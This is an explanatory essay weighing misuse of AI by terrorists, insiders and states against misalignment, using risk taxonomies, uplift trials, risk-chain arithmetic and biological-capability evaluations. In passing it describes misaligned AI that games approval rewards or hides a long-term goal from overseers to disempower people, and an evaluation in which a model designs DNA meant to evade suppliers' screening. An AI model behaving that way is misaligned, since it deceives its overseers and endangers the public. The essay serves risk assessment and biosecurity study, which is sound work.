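# Is misuse by terrorists and other bad actors the main risk from AI?

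## What misuse means and what "main risk" could mean

Artificial intelligence can play a part in an attack in two ways. A person who already wants to hurt others may ask a model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for help with something like getting hold of a poison or breaking into a hospital's network. Or a company may give an ordinary job to an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps with tools and little human input), and while doing the job the agent breaks into a computer system that nobody asked it to enter. The damage could be the same in both cases, but only in the first did a person want the attack to happen.

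Many officials, executives and researchers consider human attackers the greatest danger from AI, while others think AI systems pursuing aims nobody gave them are a graver one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning about attackers from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He says that malicious but otherwise average people may be numerous, and that given an easy way to kill millions, one of them will sooner or later use it. Settling the disagreement takes evidence about attackers, models and defences. It also takes clear definitions, because "misuse" and "main" each have several meanings in this debate.

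### Who, if anyone, is the adversary

One widely known classification, from the AI company Google DeepMind, sorts the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes, usually called accidents, and structural risks have no adversary. The paper sorts risks this way because keeping a hostile person away from a dangerous capability requires different measures from guarding against the system itself.

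They define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the intent of the developer. This excludes a government that builds its own model to write malware, because the government is using the model as its developer intended. An argument about terrorists and other bad actors is better served by a wider definition, under which misuse is any intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. That definition still excludes carelessness, however bad the result.

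Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. An explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or a bioterrorist. Developers therefore rely on safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access) to block harmful uses while allowing legitimate ones. These safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter beyond the developer's control.

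Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues say that such a system "knowingly" causes harm, but they use the word broadly, to mean that the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it. In one of their examples of misalignment, developers reward a coding system for every change that goes live, and it ends up pursuing approvals rather than good code. If a chatbot tells a joke about death to someone who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral, the case is a mistake instead, because the reason lies in the surroundings. This definition covers flattery and biased loan decisions. It also covers the case that concerns Shah and colleagues most, in which a capable system hides a long-term goal from its overseers and disempowers people to reach it.

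Their example of an accident is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A structural risk arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this category was needed because the usual division into misuse and accidents left out effects such as weakened nuclear deterrence.

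Older writing needs translating for the same reason. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes a common usage in which "accident" covers any AI system behaving in unintended ways, including misalignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they class loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. A claim that "accidents" are worse than misuse could therefore be about loss of control or about unreliable systems. The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal, and some critics doubt that misuse and misalignment can be separated at all.

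### Who the bad actors are

"Bad actors" covers people and groups with different resources, motives and access. Lone attackers have the fewest resources. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise. Terrorist groups can pool money, labour and skills. Criminals mostly want money, which gives them a reason to keep their victims alive and able to pay. Insiders have legitimate access to something dangerous, such as a pathogen collection, a power company's network or an AI developer's unreleased model. States have armies, intelligence services and trained scientists. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

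What AI adds will differ from one attacker to the next. Help that brings a novice (a person without training in the field) up to the level of a good undergraduate might matter a great deal to a lone attacker and not at all to a military laboratory full of experts. To make a definite claim, an analyst therefore needs a threat model, a stated account of who attacks, by what steps, with what resources and with what result. The claim "Terrorists could use AI to make weapons" is hard to test because it leaves nearly all of that open.

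### Uplift

An AI model's answer to a dangerous question may contain nothing that an attacker couldn't find with a search engine. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task, or a harmless proxy for one, with AI than with the other tools they have, usually the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, similarly defines uplift as the gain over publicly available research and tools.

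The method resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use the model or a control group that can't, and give both groups the same task. Graders who don't know which volunteers had the model then score the work, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift. The estimate can be zero or negative, since a model can also waste people's time or mislead them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for a further condition in which the AI does the task alone. Without that condition, researchers can't tell whether the volunteers contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

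The results depend heavily on which tools the control group may use. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a traditional search engine. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic has used "2023 level online resources", according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests. An early baseline captures everything AI has added since that date, while a baseline of today's tools, including chatbots, captures only what the newest model adds. Suppose six models in a row each raise the success rate on some task by two percentage points. Each looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, yet together they have added twelve points. But if a free open-weight model already gives the same help, holding back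 a new commercial one will prevent little, and only the comparison with today's tools shows that.

Even a well-chosen control group can give a misleading result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now have AI built in, and that control volunteers may go home and ask a chatbot. Either would shrink the measured gap between the groups and make the model look safer than it is. Morale can widen or narrow the gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists volunteers who lose heart because they have no AI, and others who work harder to show that they can do without it.

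"Novice" is also a loose term. Gupta and colleagues mostly sought people who had taken at least one college-level course in the relevant science but had not completed a degree in it, and OpenAI's "novices" have a basic technical background. Both groups therefore differ somewhat from the usual scenario of an untrained person acting alone.

Uplift can be absolute or relative. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀ and relative uplift is p₁ ÷ p₀. Suppose 1% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 2% succeed with a model. The model has doubled the success rate and raised it by one percentage point. A rise from 40% to 60% is twenty times as large in absolute terms, but the relative uplift is only 1.5.

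Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and allows comparison between very different tasks. But if nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they propose to treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. That is reasonable if the true success rate without the model is zero, but an infinite ratio may also result from a small sample. If the true rate is 1%, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in a control group of 30 people succeeds.

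Estimates of harm should use the absolute increase in the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance rises from p₀ to p₁ and the number of attempts stays fixed, the expected number of extra successful attacks is attempts × (p₁ − p₀). With 50 attempts, a rise from 1% to 2% adds half a successful attack on average, and a rise from 40% to 60% adds ten. Even the smaller increase may be intolerable if each successful attack could kill a million people.

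Small absolute effects are also very hard to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests having at least 100 people in the AI group when about 1% of attempts succeed. Even then, the chance of seeing even one success is only about 63%. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 2,300 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% at the 5% significance level. A trial with a few dozen volunteers that reports "no significant difference" has therefore not ruled out a doubling of a rare success rate.

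Researchers disagree about how much proof to demand. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard for positive findings, with a significance level of 0.005 for novel claims instead of the usual 0.05. A study could meet both standards only if it were very large.

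Cheaper tests score the model without a human user. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models, often frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. A high score does not establish that people using the model would do better at anything. One reason is that a written exam hardly tests tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. To test that skill in biology, researchers have to watch people handle biological material in a wet lab. For computer attacks, the nearest equivalent is a cyber range, a simulated network on which researchers can test an attack safely.

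### Four readings of "main risk"

Someone who calls misuse the main risk from AI may mean that it will cause the first disaster, or that it is the most frequent kind of harm. They may also mean that it has the largest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Or they may mean that a given amount of money or work would prevent more harm if spent on misuse than on any other AI risk. The claim may be true in one of these senses and false in another. The three dangers below are invented and don't represent real threats.

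| Danger | How often | Deaths each time | Expected deaths a year | Share a fixed budget could prevent | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 times a year | 5 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| B | 1 chance in 20 each year | 10,000 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| C | 1 chance in 1,000 each year | 10 million | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

A happens most often. If a disaster means at least a thousand deaths, B will very probably cause the first one, with about a 98% chance of doing so before C if the odds hold steady. C has by far the largest expected harm, but spending the budget on B would save the most lives.

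People often switch between these readings when they argue about AI risk. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most publicly known misuse involved manipulating information, such as through deepfakes of politicians and scam calls, but their paper is about harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They leave accidents aside because they judge severe harm from them less likely, which is a step towards the expected harm reading. They leave structural risks aside partly because an AI developer can do little about them, which is a judgement about where to put effort. Bengio and colleagues are close to the third reading when they speak of acting in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of risks.

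Anyone who ranks risks by which disaster would come first has to say how bad a disaster must be to count. The word "catastrophe" is best kept for harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, but individual studies set their own thresholds. Gupta and colleagues, for example, looked at scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. The effort reading is also complicated, because work on one danger can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for keeping AI systems to their developers' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

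Expected harm is the hardest of the four to estimate. People attacked one another long before AI, so only the harm that AI adds should count, and for misuse that means estimating uplift first. The answer also depends heavily on very small probabilities. C has the highest expected toll in the table at 1 chance in 1,000 a year. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, its expected toll drops to 100 deaths a year and B becomes the worst of the three. For an event that has never happened, analysts have no record they could use to determine which figure is right.

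## Why mass-casualty attacks are rare, and how AI could change that

No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, so analysts have to estimate the danger by asking how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them could succeed, and how much AI changes either number.

The existing record contains few deaths. Transformer reports that the worst biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Swiss life scientists who took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* cited the same letters as the only large-scale misuse of research in their field.

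Forecasters have long expected worse attacks than have occurred. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared had happened by the time of the review, about 25 years later. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of an attack with one of these weapons at 50% over five years. These forecasts are a good reason to ask for evidence beyond expert alarm, but the forecasters were not judging what an attacker could do with AI.

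### Too little will or too little skill

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people have no wish to commit it ("They're busy"), and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon work. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts far more weight on the lack of skill. Its author believes that large numbers of people and groups would try to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

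By making weapons easier to build, AI could add many attacks if many people want to carry one out but can't, and few if hardly anyone wants to. Attacks are rare even though thousands of people earn relevant doctorates each year, which suggests that very few people with the skill want to attack. But these people are a poor guide to everyone else, because a doctorate takes years of steady work and most people who complete one have a career to protect.

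### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

Amodei bases his argument in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on this difference between skilled people and everyone else. Someone able to release a plague today, he writes, probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, an intense grievance or some instability to want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and discipline. People with more ability may therefore tend to have less motive, and this negative correlation protects everyone.

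A sufficiently capable AI model would remove that protection by giving the loner the abilities of a virologist without the years of training and the career that make most virologists unlikely to attack. Amodei worries that a model could go beyond revealing facts and guide an average person through a process lasting weeks or months, helping when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone who doesn't understand computers.

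Amodei argues that malice is rare among capable people. Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against this, but he attributes it to a selection effect. If only capable people can succeed, the successful attackers will be capable, even if few capable people are malicious. He points to school shootings, which take little skill and which unskilled people do commit.

Amodei takes more seriously an objection he says he has rarely seen raised: people may not use a biological weapon even if they can. An attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, would take months of patience, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. He adds that mass murderers copy each other's methods. In the United States, for example, serial killing became less common and mass shootings more common, though no change in technology explains the shift.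 He still considers all this flimsy protection, since fashions change and some ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are very patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk of one over a few years, across millions of people.

The argument gives a good reason to expect more attacks, but no estimate of how many. Amodei says that a rare motive only has to appear once. How soon that would happen depends on how rare the motive is. If 100 million people could make a biological weapon and one in ten million tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. If one in a billion tried each year, there would be one attempt every ten years.

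Not everyone accepts the negative correlation. In a report for the governance institute GovAI, Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with a doctorate would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. His figure for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics is a tenth of that. One plausible reason is that people who work with viruses are more likely to think of a virus as a weapon. If he is right, AI would mostly give the ability to make such a virus to people who are less inclined to try, though there are many more of them.

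### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, and far more money and trained staff than any lone attacker. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries, while Amodei and Transformer give 14 deaths. Manheim says the cult hadn't worked out where and how to release the sarin, and Transformer estimates that the release the cult originally planned could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

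The cult's biological programme failed completely, although its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. According to Amodei, Endo tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola. The main study of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011). It drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, contrasted the two programmes, saying that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

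Governments have had similar trouble. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, has written a book on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological weapons programmes, as well as Aum's. As Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises it, these programmes achieved little of military use despite enormous spending. They depended on tacit knowledge, and secrecy made it harder for managers to check their staff's work. A terrorist group also has to work in secret, and with fewer people.

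More written information would probably not have saved Aum's biological programme, because its lead biologist was already educated in the subject. Patient help with failed experiments might have been more useful, and so might help with planning, which is where the sarin attack went wrong. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than the laboratory side. But Aum is one group from thirty years ago, and Amodei argues that advances in biology have since made the work substantially easier.

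### The risk chain

Aum got through some stages of an attack and failed at others. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of biological risk that also treats an attack as a series of steps, from forming the intention to causing a biological event. Failure at any step ends the attempt. They wanted to know whether the many people with few resources posed a larger danger than the few actors with great resources.

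The model assumes that an actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply over a middle range and levels off near certainty. The model also assumes that power follows a power law among actors, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. In the model, the chances at each step are independent, so they can be multiplied together.

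The chance of completing an attack is the chances of passing each step multiplied together, so a long chain of steps reduces weak actors' odds far more than strong actors'. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each actor tries once, and the chance of passing any one step is 20% for 10,000 lone actors, 50% for 200 insiders and 90% for 10 governments.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, lone actors | Expected successes, insiders | Expected successes, governments |
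|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 25 | 7.3 |

When an attack takes eight steps, governments account for most of the successes even though lone actors outnumber them a thousand to one, but lone actors are well ahead when it takes three. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly finds that a powerful actor would probably be behind a biological event, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls. AI would cause this shift if it did some of the steps for the attacker or made them trivial.

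Insiders matter because they already have some of the training, equipment and access that an attack requires. Culp's *Lessons not learned* describes the 2001 anthrax mailings as the work of an insider, and Amodei writes that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been responsible. An insider may need less help from AI than a novice and be better able to use it.

The table overstates the danger from governments in one respect, because it treats every government as making an attempt. A government that can build a biological weapon may not want to release one that could spread to its own people, and Amodei thinks that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Still, Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which Cassidy Nelson, one of the model's two authors, and Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, complain that AI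 companies and those around them focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups.

### A worked example

The chain can be written as a formula:

expected successes per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability of passing one step, given that the attacker has passed the steps before it. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the attacker has a 0.4 chance of making a workable plan, a 0.2 chance of learning what the work requires, a 0.1 chance of doing the physical work and a 0.25 chance of carrying out the attack. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and don't describe any real weapon. Their product is 0.002, or one success in 500 attempts.

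Suppose AI helps only with planning and learning, the two knowledge steps. If it doubles both probabilities, to 0.8 and 0.4, the chance of success rises fourfold to 0.008. If it makes both steps certain, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is 12.5 times the original figure. More knowledge can't raise it further, because the chance then depends only on the other two steps.

| Effect of AI on the two knowledge steps | Success per attempt | Successes a year, 5 attempts | Successes a year, 20 attempts |
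|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Both probabilities double | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Both steps become certain | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

At five attempts a year, the average wait for a success falls from 100 years to 25 if AI doubles the chance of getting through each knowledge step, and to 8 if it makes both steps certain. AI could also increase the number of attempts, since people who would never have considered such a weapon might try once it looked feasible. Twenty attempts a year, without any gain in skill, would also cut the wait to 25 years. If both steps became certain as well, there would be a success every two years on average, a fiftyfold rise.

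That last figure is probably too high, because it assumes the newcomers have the same practical skill as the original attackers. Amodei is worried about newcomers who have less. If the 15 additional attempts come from people with only a 0.02 chance of doing the physical work, they add 0.075 successes a year, and the total is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Righetti has tried to estimate each step in such a chain for lone attackers or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. His model has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try each year, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further help from AI. He then supposes that future AI enables another 10% of people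 with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. With no new countermeasures, the chance rises to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and that the attempt rate doubles among people without a biology doctorate. The risk grows only about sevenfold, partly because most of the newly able people are still less likely to try than laboratory biologists. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for Righetti's scenario with AI. Much of the model rests on judgement because there has been no successful attack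 of this kind to learn from.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The steps in a real attack are seldom independent, because a group that plans well is likely to be good at other things too. Multiplying the average probabilities for each step can therefore understate the chance of success. Suppose half of all groups pass each of four steps with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the four averages gives a success rate of about 6%. The true average is about 33%, roughly five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the competent half.

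Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. Ouagrham-Gormley points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Novices in a laboratory trial described in the article often received plausible but wrong answers. A novice might believe the knowledge steps were complete and discover the error only in the laboratory, or never. Setting the probability of success at those steps to 1 therefore overstates the attacker's chances.

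Attackers can also try again. If each try at the physical work has a 0.1 chance of success and the tries are independent, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. In the worked example, that alone would raise the chance of the whole attack succeeding from 0.002 to 0.013. But each try takes time and money and gives the police another chance to notice. An attacker who fails because they lack a particular skill may also keep failing for that reason, and then ten tries are little more likely to succeed than one. Amodei's comparison with technical support matters most here, because a model that could diagnose failures would make each new try more likely to succeed than the last. AI would then be helping with the physical step too, so the 12.5-fold limit in the example would no longer hold.

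How much protection remains depends on the hardest step. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. If the physical step in the example had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, perfect knowledge would still multiply the risk by 12.5, but five attempts a year would produce, on average, one success every 800 years.

Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that biology has such a step. In his view, one stage in developing a new agent capable of global harm is vastly harder than the rest, AI doesn't make it easier, and only actors with great resources could get past it. If he is right, the large number of potential lone attackers hardly matters for the worst outcomes. His case is theoretical, though, and concerns novel agents. He expects the world to cope better with a known disease, because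 doctors and officials would already understand it, but one could still kill many people before they contained it.

### Why computer attacks are different

An attack on a computer network may need no physical work. Finding a weakness, writing the code, getting in and moving through the network all happen on computers, so AI can in principle help with every step or carry out the whole attack. In the worked example, raising two of the four probabilities to 1 could multiply the chance of success by at most 12.5, while raising all four to 1 could multiply it by 500, from 0.002 to 1.

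Cyberattacks are also much easier to retry. A program can try many targets at once, detect within seconds whether something worked and change its approach, so the number of attempts depends more on computing power than on how many people want to attack. Götting says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber skills is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically require slow, expensive laboratory experiments. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage.

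He still worries more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. Software companies can use the same AI models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. An attacker who wants mass deaths also has to turn a break-in into physical harm, for example by cutting off power or disrupting hospitals for long enough to kill. Backup generators and staff who can work by hand make this harder, even for an attacker with better code.

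## Biological knowledge tests and trials with written plans

Learning and planning are the easiest steps of a biological attack to study, because researchers can test them on paper, without handling pathogens.

### What models score alone

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and their colleagues, averaged about 22%.

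Models now score far higher. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gives scores of 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

The marking makes these gaps look wider than they are, because misjudging one statement loses the whole question. Suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would then get only 22% of the questions right. The last column of the table converts each score in this way, but only roughly, since the real questions vary in length.

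| Who took the test | Questions right | Source | Statements right, if every question had five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues | 55% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues | 74% |
| Novices with AI models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% | Anthropic | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% | Anthropic | 89% |

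After this conversion, novices with only the internet did little better than a coin toss on each statement. Mythos Preview still had a large lead over the experts, making fewer than half as many mistakes per statement.

An important limit of the test is that each question describes the problem clearly. A novice in a laboratory would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and then describe it well enough for a model to help.

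Anthropic also uses longer tasks, in which a model designs a complex process from beginning to end. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two of these, and the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In another test, a model had to design DNA that would both work and get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. It could design DNA that worked or DNA that passed the checks, but it couldn't reliably do both at once.

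### People with and without a model

Two trials from 2024 found little benefit from giving people an AI model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to plan large biological attacks on paper (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Those who used one model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and those who used another scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public models, which sometimes refused to answer.

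OpenAI's trial the same year involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant either, but trials of this size can easily miss a modest effect, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of 2026. The experts gained more than the students, although people often assume that AI helps novices most, perhaps because experts ask better questions and notice more of the bad answers.

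In a small trial by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, false statements from AI models misled some of the participants (*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, 2025). He asked biologists who had graduate training but didn't know the subject to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Those who used a model did slightly worse than the others, though not significantly so.

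The 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. For most of this group's longer coding and design tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI. People using AI could consult several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Those working without AI used web search with its AI features turned off. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

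After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. The effect is large by either measure, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio for no effect.

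The novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design task, where they scored 0.534 and the controls scored 0.582. Everyone in that task had received the main published paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left less for a model to add. If so, part of the benefit on the other tasks came from help finding the right source. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the written answers and found that people with AI corrected major errors more often, which suggests a second benefit.

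Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI scored above the experts' average on three of them. The result doesn't show how novices with AI would compare with experts who also had it.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad exam on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. In most of the tests, the novices failed to use some of the help available to them. They might do better by deferring to the model more, since Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference was associated with higher scores.

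The volunteers had no way to tell which answers were right, and they were much too confident. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the controls. Deferring to AI is riskier in an attack than in an exam, because a confident mistake loses one mark in an exam but could set back someone building a weapon by months.

The trial's results probably apply more to people who are used to chatbots than to novices in general, because some participants had experience testing language models. Nearly 90% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The gain on written tasks also may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that access to AI did not improve completion of the main sequence of laboratory tasks.

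### How a high score can hide a fatal error

Written plans are harder to grade than exam questions, which have correct answers, so graders usually use a rubric that lists what a sound plan should contain and gives points for each item. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial of this kind, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

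Adding up points can overrate a laboratory plan, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. A plan could score 95 out of 100, losing five points for such a step, and fail every time anyone followed it as written. The method works well for essays, where one weak paragraph does limited damage.

Anthropic dealt with this problem in its Mythos Preview trial by counting fatal errors separately. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, 16 hours of working time to write a full protocol for a demanding, published virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each an error that would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic also had the model do the task alone, as an agent.

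| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average fatal errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one from the Mythos Preview group had two fatal errors, and all but two of that group's protocols had at least four.

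These groups are small, so an improvement of one or two errors from one model to the next is weak evidence of a trend. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, which is hard to explain by the models alone. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and some groups may have had better biologists.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the biologists with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors, or 10% of the gates. Even an average of 1.8 could leave few plans that work, because a plan must pass all 18 gates. If a writer has a 10% chance of failing each gate, and the gates are independent, the chance of passing them all is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. With an average of 4.3 errors, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Both figures are probably too low, since errors tend to cluster in the work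 of weaker writers.

A written plan can also lead graders to underestimate an attacker, because they mark it once, while an attacker could spend months on it, consult other people and fix mistakes as they appeared. However, Anthropic notes that the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours and access to Mythos Preview to work out a detailed scenario for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also saw the model elaborate on a volunteer's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. The knowledge barrier therefore seems to hold back capable biologists from other fields more than specialists, who need a model's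 help less.

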